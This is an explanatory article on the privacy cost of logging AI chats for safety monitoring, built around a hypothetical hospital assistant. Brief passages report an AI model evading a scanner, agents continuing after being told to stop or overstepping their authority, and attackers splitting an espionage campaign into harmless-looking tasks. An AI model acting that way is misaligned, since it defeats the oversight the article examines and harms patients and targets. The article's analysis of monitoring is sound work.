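# The privacy cost of logging AI interactions for safety monitoring

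## What an AI interaction log contains and who uses it

An interaction log is a stored record of the prompts people send to an AI system, the system's outputs, and data attached to both, such as the account, the time and the results of automated checks. Companies that provide AI models keep such logs, and so do many of the organisations that build products on those models. One of the main reasons is safety monitoring, in which machines or people examine a deployed system's interactions for misuse of the system or misbehaviour by it. Some of these problems can be detected only by comparing many interactions, which requires a record of them.

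The same records hold very personal material. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of six US developers' privacy policies, argues that a chat can reveal far more than a form or a search query because people supply the context along with the fact. In its example, someone who asks a chatbot for advice may disclose that they have HIV and that they got it from injecting drugs.

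### One entry in a hospital's log

Suppose a hospital offers patients a chat assistant that answers questions about treatment and can look up and move appointments. It handles 100,000 conversations a month, and patients type five identifiers, such as a name or a phone number, in each one. The log gains 500,000 identifiers a month and, if nothing is deleted, holds six million after a year.

One evening a patient, Marta Lindqvist, asks for an earlier appointment. Her entry in the log might look like this:

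| Field | What the log stores |
|---|---|
| Account | Patient portal account 20417 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 22:14 |
| IP address | 203.0.113.45 |
| Prompt | Her name, hospital record number, insurance number, mobile number and email address. She is 58 and drives the school bus in Millbrook. She has blacked out twice since starting new epilepsy tablets, once at the wheel, and wants to see the neurologist sooner. |
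| Output | Advice to stop driving and to ring the on-call line tonight, and a new appointment on 5 March |
| Classifier score | 0.07 for "attempt to read another patient's data" |
| Tool calls | Opened record 4471902; read the medication list (two drugs for epilepsy, one for depression); searched the neurology calendar; moved the appointment from 19 March to 5 March |

The prompt and the output are the content of the entry. The account, the time and the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) are metadata, which the patient never types. Consumer services often collect more metadata. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists browser settings, device identifiers and a general location worked out from the IP address, as well as the name, date of birth and payment details that come with an account.

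The classifier score comes from a program that rates how closely an interaction resembles a kind of misuse, in this case an attempt to access someone else's records. A score above the hospital's threshold would raise a flag, which signals that an interaction or account may need action. Marta's score of 0.07 is below the threshold, so it raises no flag.

The last field exists because the assistant is an agent, meaning it acts through other software as well as answering. The agent trace is the part of a log that records an agent's intermediate steps, tool calls and data access. Marta's trace repeats her record number and also contains the drug for depression, which she never mentioned. An agent's log can therefore contain more about a person than they chose to tell the agent.

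If the hospital's software passes each prompt to an outside model provider, there may be a second log there. The provider sees the hospital as its customer and the hospital's server as the sender, but the text still includes Marta's name, her phone number and the mention of her blackouts. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifier outputs derived from them.

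### Who uses the records

People never read most log entries. Automated classifiers scan them and pass a small share to abuse investigators, who decide whether a flag points to real misuse and what to do about the account. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which sets the rules for the company's most capable models, describes this order of access. By default, no employee can read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. At the hospital, the investigator might be a privacy officer who wants to know why one portal account has asked about eleven different record numbers in a week.

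Engineers use the log to trace faults. If the assistant moves an appointment to the wrong day, they need to see its tool calls in order, but they can usually do without the patient's name. Auditors use the log to check whether the hospital followed its own rules, including those on who may open the log. According to OpenAI's privacy policy, administrators of a business account may also be able to read the content of people who join it.

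Courts and public authorities outside the organisation can also obtain the record. Under the same policy, OpenAI may disclose personal data to government authorities to comply with a legal obligation, and a lawful subpoena can oblige it to keep data that a user has asked it to delete. A hospital that designs its log only for its own staff overlooks the courts and authorities, whose access it cannot refuse.

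### Safety monitoring, training and analytics

Safety monitoring, training and product analytics often use the same stored conversations. Safety monitoring looks for misuse or misbehaviour and may lead to action against an account, so it requires a way to tell which interactions belong together. Training uses conversations to change the model and requires little information about who wrote them. Product analytics measures how people use the service, for example how many patients give up before they reach an appointment, and mostly requires totals.

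Some providers make these distinctions explicit. OpenAI's developer documentation separates abuse monitoring logs from "application state", the data a feature stores in order to work, such as the earlier part of a conversation that the user will continue tomorrow. It addresses training separately, saying that since March 2023 the company has not trained on data sent through its developer interface unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that the company began retaining business data for its newer models to detect misuse, and that it has never trained on such data without explicit permission.

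King and colleagues coded 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, while typically excluding business customers' data. (For Amazon, the finding rests on a notice in the chat interface, since the written policies did not mention AI training.) Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary of the same study, reports that companies with several products also routinely merge chats with search queries, purchases and social media activity. These findings are based on what the companies wrote, mostly as of May 2025, and cannot establish what their systems did with any particular chat.

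Even when a user opts out of training, conversations flagged for safety review can still be used for it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's privacy policy that says the company will use flagged conversations to improve its models despite an opt-out, including to get better at detecting harmful content. Anthropic's notice on model training also lists flagged conversations among its training data. This is sensible because a classifier learns from examples of what it should catch. But the flagged conversation, perhaps flagged by mistake, may well be the one the user would least like to see reused.

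How long a copy is kept also depends on its purpose. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives consumers a limit of two years for the text of a flagged chat, seven years for its classifier scores and five years for a de-identified training copy. If the hospital says only "we log for safety", it leaves most questions about how entries are used and how long they are kept unanswered. Marta's entry contains the same words whoever opens it, so only rules and technical barriers can keep an entry stored for one purpose from being used for another.

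### What identifies a person

Removing Marta's name from the entry does not make it anonymous, and a good deal of law and engineering depends on the stages between a named entry and an anonymous one.

A direct identifier is a detail that identifies a person by itself. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its 2023 guidance on de-identifying government datasets that this depends on the "operational context", which includes what else the data holder or an attacker knows. Marta typed five direct identifiers: her name, record number, insurance number, mobile number and email address. The metadata can also identify a person. For example, a hospital administrator can find the name behind account 20417 with one look-up, though a stranger could not.

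A quasi-identifier is a detail that doesn't identify anyone by itself but can single a person out in combination with others. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data protection authorities, give the example of a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. Marta's age, town and occupation work the same way. Many people are 58 and many live in Millbrook, but the town may have only one school bus driver of that age.

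De-identification means removing or replacing identifiers in data, but it does not guarantee that the data can't be traced to a person. If the hospital blanks out all five of Marta's direct identifiers, the entry still describes a 58-year-old school bus driver in Millbrook who blacked out at the wheel. Her employer would recognise her at once. Working out who a de-identified record is about is called re-identification. NIST quotes the US health department's guidance on health data, which says that properly de-identified records keep a risk of identification that is "very small" but "not zero". At 100,000 conversations a month, the hospital needs software to remove the identifiers, and the software makes errors. These are measured by recall, the share of real identifiers that the software finds, and precision, the share of what it removes that was a real identifier.

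Instead of blanking out Marta's name and account number, the hospital could replace them with a pseudonym, a token that always stands for the same person or account. If all her conversations carry the token K-7731, an investigator can see that the same patient wrote nine times in a month without learning who she is. The hospital probably keeps a table that links tokens to patients. Korff, in a handbook for data protection officers, quotes the definition of pseudonymisation in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires the holder to keep such additional information separate and protected. Pseudonymised data is still personal data under the GDPR, because Recital 26, reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data*, counts it as information on an identifiable person if someone could use additional information to attribute it to a person.

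This holds even when the data contains no names. The EDPB describes an advertising firm that receives only pseudonyms, which websites derive from visitors' device settings. The firm has no names or email addresses, but the EDPB considers that it identifies visitors because it can tell them apart and show each of them different advertisements.

Anonymous data is data that nobody can trace to a person by means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR does not apply to it, so the label is valuable and worth checking. The EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant in reality, though not zero, given the cost, the time, the technology and the other information within reach. The same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute that decides for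 itself what to do with them. Whether those excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could find out. If a contractor analyses the same excerpts on the hospital's instructions, they are personal data for the contractor whenever the hospital can identify the patients. The EDPB does not treat a contract clause that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition, and accepts such clauses only as a complement to technical measures.

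Marta's entry is hard to anonymize by this standard while keeping the conversation readable. Monthly totals come closer to being anonymous, particularly with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what the hospital publishes.

Privacy terms vary in meaning and use, so two organisations that both describe their logs as pseudonymised may have done different things to them. The EDPB uses "pseudonymisation" more broadly than NIST does, to include changes to quasi-identifiers such as age ranges. The *De-Identification Handbook* points out that the GDPR does not use the word "de-identification" at all.

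### Zero data retention, and why monitoring pulls the other way

Some customers prefer a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) names one exception, images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review and reporting. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that real-time safety classifiers still check all traffic under ZDR. The agreement binds only the provider, so Marta's hospital could have a ZDR contract and still keep every word she typed on its own servers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on offering ZDR for their strongest models. Both have since moved towards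 storage that the customer controls.

They disagreed because monitoring works best with records that are complete, linked and kept for a long time, and each of those properties makes an exposed record more harmful. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Any single variation may look harmless, so a detector needs the full wording, a link between the attempts, and enough history to hold them all. In Marta's case, the full wording includes her blackout at the wheel, linking connects it to her eight other conversations that month, and a long history gives a thief who copies the log years of her conversations instead of a week's. OpenAI acknowledges that for many organisations, a requirement to let the provider retain sensitive content conflicts with their security obligations or with commitments to the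 people they serve. A hospital has a duty to protect patients both from intruders who read their records through the assistant and from leaks of their logged conversations, and the same patient may be harmed in both ways.

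## Deciding what monitoring needs on record

The hospital can make a leak less harmful by recording less, but it may then miss the detail that would have exposed an intruder. How much it can leave out depends on what it wants to detect. Checking for stolen passwords doesn't require any conversation text, and the hospital can block a single dangerous request without keeping earlier conversations. Monitoring covers at least six tasks that need different data, and a log built for the most demanding task holds far more than the others use.

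### The least that each task requires

To block a single harmful exchange, a classifier reads the prompt and the draft answer before the answer goes out. It needs the full text, often including earlier turns, but it doesn't need the user's name, and nothing has to be stored. Such checks run even under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, so blocking alone cannot justify keeping a log. The operator may want a daily count of blocked requests to notice when a classifier has become too strict, but that count contains nothing about any individual user.

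A detector can find a pattern across sessions or accounts only by comparing interactions, so it needs a link between them and something to compare. A pseudonym can provide the link. If the hospital already knows the pattern, the detector can work with little data. A running count of different record numbers for each account is enough to catch the portal account that asks about eleven in a week. An attacker who keeps rewording a forbidden request is harder to catch, because the detector can recognise the resemblance only from the text or from a numerical summary of its meaning. If the attacker also uses several accounts, the pseudonym no longer connects the attempts. The hospital then has to compare IP addresses or devices, and it has to collect these from every patient to find the few accounts that share them.

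Someone who has stolen a patient's password may not type anything unusual. The signs of theft are in the metadata, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar device or country, activity at an odd hour, or a sudden jump in the number of requests. The hospital has to link this metadata to an account and keep a few weeks of it to know what is normal for that account. If Marta always signs in from Millbrook in the evening, a session from another country at four in the morning deserves a second check, whatever the conversation is about.

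A monitor detects that an agent has exceeded its authority by comparing what the agent was allowed to do with what it did. Suppose the assistant had made room for Marta on 5 March by cancelling another patient's appointment. Its reply to her would look normal, and only the agent trace would show the cancellation. IT Brief UK reported a real case in which an OpenAI model took steps to get round a scanner and described them that way in its comments and reasoning traces. OpenAI, which had previously judged whether each action was allowed, responded by tracking the direction of the whole session.

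A monitor can also do this work shortly after the event. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's system reviews the tool use and reasoning of the company's own coding agents after each session and passes suspicious cases to people. The trace therefore has to be kept after the session ends, but this kind of review gives no reason to keep every trace for months. OpenAI has since extended such monitoring to all tool-using work that GPT-6 Astra does for outside customers. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If monitors can learn less from a model's reasoning, they have to rely more on the record of its actions.

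An incident investigator has to reconstruct what happened and whom it affected. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that operators record inputs, outputs, the model version, its configuration and other runtime details. It also recommends a time-stamped history of changes to the model, its safety filters and its access to tools. Much of this describes the system and contains nothing about patients. If the assistant began to give bad advice after an update on 2 March, the hospital can keep the record of that update for years with almost no loss of privacy.

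Deciding how long to keep the conversations is harder, because the hospital can investigate only what it still has when someone notices a problem. Automated monitors miss a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The share may be quite different for misuse or bad medical advice. Still, a patient who followed bad advice in March may not complain until June, and if the hospital deleted the text in April, nobody can check what the assistant told her. Once a complaint arrives, the hospital can set the relevant entries aside and continue deleting the rest.

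Searching for unforeseen harms rarely requires knowing who wrote what, although it seems to require recording everything because nobody can list the useful fields in advance. For example, software that groups conversations by subject could show that many patients ask whether they can halve their tablets to save money. The hospital could then delete the text and keep the finding.

The periods in this table are judgements about how long each task takes, before any legal minimum.

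| Task | Content or metadata | Linked or unlinked | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a single harmful exchange | Content of the current conversation | Unlinked | Seconds, with no storage afterwards |
| Spot a pattern across sessions or accounts | Counts or classifier scores for a known pattern; content for a new one | Linked by pseudonym, and by IP address or device across accounts | As long as the slowest pattern the operator hopes to catch, usually weeks |
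| Detect stolen credentials | Metadata | Linked to an account | A few weeks |
| Notice an agent that exceeds its authority | Agent trace, with the agent's instructions and permissions | Linked within one task | Until a review after the task, usually days |
| Investigate an incident | Content and trace of the affected interactions; system versions and settings | Linked to the people affected | Until someone notices the incident, then until the case closes |
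| Find harms nobody thought to look for | Content, from a sample or briefly from all conversations | Mostly unlinked | Until software has grouped the conversations |

### Misuse that no single request reveals

Of the entries in the table, the content needed to find new patterns intrudes most on privacy, because an operator has to hold everyone's conversations, linked, for weeks to find them. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI argued that some memory across requests is unavoidable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which took effect in June for its most capable models, cites attackers who keep rewording a prompt and larger campaigns such as state espionage and data extortion. Anthropic says the larger campaigns can be detected only when classifiers can look across many requests, and concludes that it has to retain prompts and outputs for a time to analyse them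 together.

OpenAI made much the same case in August. It wrote that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together, as when people probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also included the risk of an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. OpenAI's existing checks for ZDR customers cover each interaction separately and would miss these cases. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) gives the example of someone who develops malware by spreading the requests over several conversations to avoid detection.

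Linking requests from the same account can make attackers much easier to identify. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After one such request, the chance that its sender is an attacker is about 1 in 5,000, which is too low to act on. Ten such requests from the same account multiply the odds by 2 ten times, or by 1,024 in total, and raise the chance to about 9%, which is enough to justify a closer look. If the operator can't tell that the ten requests came from one account, it can only judge each one separately, with a chance of about 1 in 5,000 that the sender is an attacker.

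The calculation assumes that the ten requests are independent evidence, which they usually are not. Someone who tests clients' security for a living will send all ten for honest reasons. Linking requests is therefore more useful for choosing whom to look at than for determining who is guilty.

The calculation also uses no text. The operator needs a score for each request, which a classifier can compute as the request is processed, and a pseudonym under which to add up the scores. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia observes that a system must retain something over time to detect behaviour over time. He says the two companies disagree about how much raw content a provider needs beyond the signals it derives. This seems right, and it means that Anthropic's conclusion goes further than its premise. Attacks that are visible only across requests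 give the operator a reason to keep something about each request, but that could be a score.

Stored text has two advantages over stored scores. First, a score covers only what the classifier measured at the time, so investigators who learn of a new attack technique in May cannot search April's scores for it. Second, someone has to distinguish attackers from honest testers, which usually means reading what they wrote. Under OpenAI's alternative, the customer keeps control of the text for this purpose, and OpenAI receives only an alert.

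### What investigators could see in two 2025 cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the espionage case that the company cites. The attackers split their operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a law firm's summary, adds that the Chinese state-sponsored group posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic's chatbot Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

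Real security firms ask for such help every day, so a classifier that saw one request had little reason to doubt the story. The story is much harder to believe when the same customer is testing 30 unrelated organisations, some of them government agencies, but they can be counted only by looking across many sessions. The estimate of how much Claude did by itself must also rest on a record of the separate steps. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic then banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. To do this, it needed to know which accounts belonged to the operation and which organisations had been targeted. A store of risk scores would not have contained the targets' names.

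Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes the extortion case among its examples of criminals who use AI coding agents to work at a larger scale. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports at least 17 victims within one month, including healthcare organisations and emergency services. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a log covering only one week would have recorded about four of them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what might once have taken a team. This may make such crimes easier to detect, since work that several people used to do on their own machines can now pass through one provider's log.

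The same report covers North Korean workers who obtain remote jobs by fraud. Their requests for coding help look the same as any other programmer's, so a monitor can learn almost nothing from the content of one request and has to rely mostly on links between requests. But the report also lists a North Korean malware campaign under "auto-disruption", so automated safeguards do catch at least some operations. Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include influence operations, fraud and biological misuse.

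These cases are good evidence that linked records help investigators, and for the espionage victims the content plainly mattered too. They are weaker evidence for the policy Anthropic uses them to defend. Anthropic caught both groups in 2025, before it required retention from customers with ZDR agreements, so it evidently had the records it needed under the older rules. Anthropic is also the main source for what its investigators saw, and it has an interest in the conclusion. Outsiders cannot tell how much of either campaign a detector would have found using only scores.

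### Whether to watch only for the gravest threats

In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, De Mello Barreto (2025) considers what the US government could require of AI companies and argues for much narrower monitoring, focused on catastrophic misuse, above all engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. Under one design he describes, automated systems would scan only for predefined indicators of such misuse. The law could forbid companies from handing over unflagged conversations in bulk, make them delete what they collect after a set period unless a warrant requires them to keep it, and bar the police from using that data to pursue lesser offences.

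De Mello Barreto begins with a 1974 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that the government could require banks to keep records of transactions. The Court did so partly because the requirement covered specific categories of transaction and the government still needed legal process to see the records. Conversations with an AI system can expose intimate thoughts and relationships, which bank records rarely do. He points to later rulings that gave emails and phone location data more protection, and infers that courts may find blanket monitoring of AI users constitutionally suspect.

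A narrow purpose guards against the familiar problem of an agency collecting data to stop terrorists and then using it to look for benefit fraud. But the rule would work badly for a hospital, which also has a duty to prevent harms that are far from catastrophic, such as someone snooping in a neighbour's records, a stolen portal password or an agent cancelling the wrong appointment. De Mello Barreto's proposal concerns what a state may compel, and he accepts that US law already gives companies considerable freedom to monitor their own services.

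A provider that monitors for only a few threats may still need a large log. If someone could spread a pathogen project over forty harmless-looking questions, a provider that wants to catch it from the text has to keep every user's questions until the fortieth arrives. It can keep a smaller log only by scanning each exchange as it happens and discarding whatever does not match its indicators, but then it loses the patterns that those indicators were not built to recognise. A provider's own log is also incomplete because, as De Mello Barreto notes, people whom one company bans can move to another company's model, or use several from the start. This gives companies a reason to share warnings and weakens the case for any one of them to keep ever longer records.

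### What European law requires

The EU AI Act sets three logging duties for "high-risk" systems, its term for AI in certain sensitive uses and regulated products. Article 12 requires that these systems can automatically record events relevant to finding risks and to monitoring the system in use, throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system under its name, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both minimums apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

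None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

An assistant that answers questions and moves appointments is probably not high-risk. But Annex III includes systems for the triage of emergency patients, and some software that gives medical advice counts as a medical device. Marta's exchange comes close to both, since the assistant told her to ring the on-call line that night and brought her appointment forward by 14 days. If the hospital intends the assistant to judge how urgently patients need care, it should find out before December 2027 whether the assistant counts as high-risk.

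Article 12 refers to events and does not explicitly require a log to contain prompts or outputs. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include the time of each use and the input that led to a match. A hospital could therefore argue that times, model versions, tool calls and classifier scores satisfy the Act in most cases. It would need to show that these are enough to trace a fault, because the Act requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Records also need to be quick to assemble. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Act's separate rules on serious incidents allow 10 days to report a death and 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

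The GDPR's data minimisation principle, in Article 5(1)(c), by contrast, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The hospital can test each row of the table for necessity by naming the task, asking whether it could reasonably do the task with less, and dropping whatever it cannot justify. A general purpose such as "safety" fails the first step because it does not name a specific task. The data must also be adequate. If a log has too little detail to reveal the misuse it is meant to detect, the hospital has intruded on people's privacy without any benefit.

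Sidhu and colleagues apply the same idea to incident monitoring, and advise operators to avoid health data unless it is essential. They concede that minimisation can remove the detail an investigator needs to trace an incident, and leave each operator to weigh the two according to the system's risk. The advice is difficult for a hospital to follow literally, since almost any patient's message contains health data and the hospital can collect less of it only by storing less text. The AI Act's duty to keep a record of events for at least six months is also a poor justification for keeping Marta's account of her blackouts for as long.

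### The hospital's log, task by task

Using the table, the hospital can split Marta's entry into parts and delete each on its own schedule. For the live check, it stores only her score of 0.07. To catch people who read others' records, it keeps a weekly count of the record numbers each pseudonymous account asks about. Marta's count is one because she asked only about her own record, and the hospital can keep such counts for six months without keeping anything she wrote. It puts her sign-in time, IP address and device in a separate store, used to check for stolen passwords, and empties that store after eight weeks.

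For monitoring, the agent trace needs to show that the assistant opened the record of the patient who had signed in and moved only her appointment. It does not need to include the names of her three drugs. The hospital can keep this outline of the trace for six months, which would also help it meet Articles 19 and 26(6) if the assistant turns out to be high-risk.

The hospital still has to decide how long to keep the full text, which could help it find new patterns, investigate incidents and discover unknown harms. Suppose it keeps the text for 30 days, the period that Anthropic chose in June 2026 for its most capable models. The stored conversations would then contain about 500,000 identifiers at any time, rather than a number that keeps growing. Before the hospital deletes the text, software can group the conversations by subject and save the number in each group. For late complaints, the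 hospital can copy any medical advice into the patient's medical record, which it has to keep anyway and which her doctors ought to see. Marta's neurologist could then still find out in June that the assistant had told Marta to stop driving.

The 30-day limit doesn't apply to flagged conversations, which the hospital has to keep until someone has dealt with them. If the classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 200, a reviewer will see 500 innocent patients' conversations every month. A lower threshold would catch more intruders but expose more patients, so the hospital should count false flags as a loss of privacy as well as a use of staff time.

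This log would miss misuse that unfolds over three months in a form nobody has described in advance, because the first two months of text would be deleted before the pattern was complete. To catch it, the hospital would have to keep three times as much text, containing 1.5 million identifiers at any moment.

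## Estimating the harm a stored log can do

Keeping three times as much text is reasonable if a leak would only embarrass a few people, but not if it would ruin lives. To choose, the hospital has to estimate the harm its log could do, which depends on what people write and who might read it. A thief who read Marta's entry could phone her with a convincing scam. She could lose her job if her employer saw it, and the police might investigate her because she is a bus driver who blacked out at the wheel.

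### What people tell chatbots

Much of the public evidence comes from WildChat, a dataset of about one million conversations with ChatGPT's models, collected by offering free access to people who agreed to share their chats. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) searched conversations from this dataset for personal details and found them in 48% of translation tasks and 16% of code-editing tasks. Names appear even in these tasks because people paste in whole letters or files, and presumably the names often belong to others who never used the chatbot. The same study found detailed sexual preferences and drug habits in messages that contained no identifier, so a count of identifiers understates how sensitive a log is. Some of the names it counted may be harmless, since a name in a chat can belong to a public figure or a fictional character.

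Health and relationships take up a small share of ordinary use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify messages from about 1.1 million consumer conversations. About 5.7% of messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. But on such a large service, even a small share can be many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

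Surveys give much higher figures because they count people instead of messages. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT, and nearly half said they had discussed health with it, while more than a third said they had discussed their finances. The two kinds of figure are compatible. If every message had an independent 5.7% chance of concerning health, a user would have an even chance of raising it at least once in 12 messages. Real users differ more than that, and some never mention their health, but the calculation shows why a long history is more revealing than a short one even when most of it is dull.

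The hospital's rates are at least this high. Almost everyone who writes to its assistant is a patient with a medical question, so even the fact that someone appears in the log is health information.

### Courts and police

A court can prevent an operator from deleting its logs, even in a dispute that has nothing to do with its users. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. It and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but the order suspended this for consumer accounts and most API customers. The order did not affect customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because OpenAI did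 not store their outputs.

OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. By then the parties were arguing over how many conversations the publishers could see. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, because more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Wang rejected that proposal in November 2025 and ordered the company to produce all 20 million after de-identification. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He gave weight to the fact that users had sent their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls investigators secretly record.

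If those conversations cover the same subjects as the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified, more than a million of them concern health, fitness or self-care. A protective order limits who may read them and for what purpose. The orders show that people lost control of their chats, since they could no longer rely on a deleted chat being gone. It is still only a fear that a reader will recognise somebody in the sample, and how realistic that fear is depends on how easily de-identified text can be traced to a person.

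The hospital could receive a similar order if a patient sued it over bad advice. Under its retention policy, the log normally holds 30 days of text, or 100,000 conversations. If a court suspended deletion for about four and a half months, as Wang did, the log would grow to about 550,000 conversations, so the hospital should plan for both figures.

Police requests are rarer but can have more serious consequences for the user. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information on 132 accounts in response, according to its report for that period. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the end of that year, so the average user's chance of having data disclosed was tiny. These figures are two years old, and the service has since grown to about three times that size.

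In October 2025 Forbes reported that US federal investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts, the first known case of its kind. The administrator of a child abuse site had told an undercover agent about two harmless things he had asked ChatGPT, and the investigators asked OpenAI who had written those prompts. They seem to have identified the man by other means, but the method matters to anyone who designs a log because it can identify a person from a piece of text. It works only if the operator stores searchable text linked to an account.

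Few people would object to that warrant, but prosecutors have also used message records in cases that divide the public, including some about health. In 2022, Nebraska police got a warrant for Facebook messages between a mother and her 17-year-old daughter, which prosecutors used to convict both over an illegal abortion. A patient who asks the hospital's assistant about abortion pills, illegal drugs or driving with epilepsy leaves a similar record. The fear that prosecutors could use a hospital chatbot's log this way is well founded, because the same kind of warrant would apply, but unlike the use of private messages, it is not documented.

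### Staff and contractors

An operator's employees and contractors can read a log without breaking in. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations, sometimes in full. They rate the chatbot's replies so that the company can make it less flattering and less inclined to pose as human. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users knew people were reading them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

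Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's safety teams, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which relays more of Cox's findings. The loss of privacy from the contractors' reading therefore comes from keeping conversations for training, and a log used only for safety monitoring need not cause it. But if the same store serves both uses, text kept for safety is also available for quality review.

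The filter also has to cover more than the conversation under review. Tech Times UK reports that the material comes with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including past prompts, hobbies, background and possibly location. Suppose the hospital sent a contractor Marta's request for an earlier appointment along with such a summary. Even if the hospital had cut her occupation and town from the request, the summary could include them from another conversation, and the contractor could still learn that she is a school bus driver in Millbrook.

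Contractors for Meta described worse exposure a year earlier. Shibu (2025), in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*, reported that several had seen phone numbers and email addresses in real chats with Meta's chatbot, and that two had seen selfies. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what personal information contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects may see some while working. On those projects, then, Meta permitted the exposure rather than failing to filter it out.

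These reports document strangers reading chatbot logs, but none describes a contractor who used what they read against a user. Such abuse has happened with other intimate records. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, which sells home security cameras, had viewed thousands of recordings of women in private rooms over several months. In one respect the risk is higher at a hospital than at a global company, because hospital staff live among their patients. A contractor in another country is unlikely to know Marta, whereas a receptionist in Millbrook may have children on her bus.

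### Theft and leaks

Theft of logs is hard to measure because thieves usually have no reason to reveal that they have read one. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, used bait to detect it. Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company, and his team planted secrets in about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that every prompt carried its own web links and working keys to an empty account at Amazon's cloud service. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so when somebody did, the team knew that the prompt had been read and which provider had handled it.

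The team found attackers at three companies that host AI models. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred keys. The attackers tested some of the keys within hours and tried to add their own users to the account. Real customers' requests were passing through the same systems, and Dragos concluded that the attackers almost certainly copied those as well.

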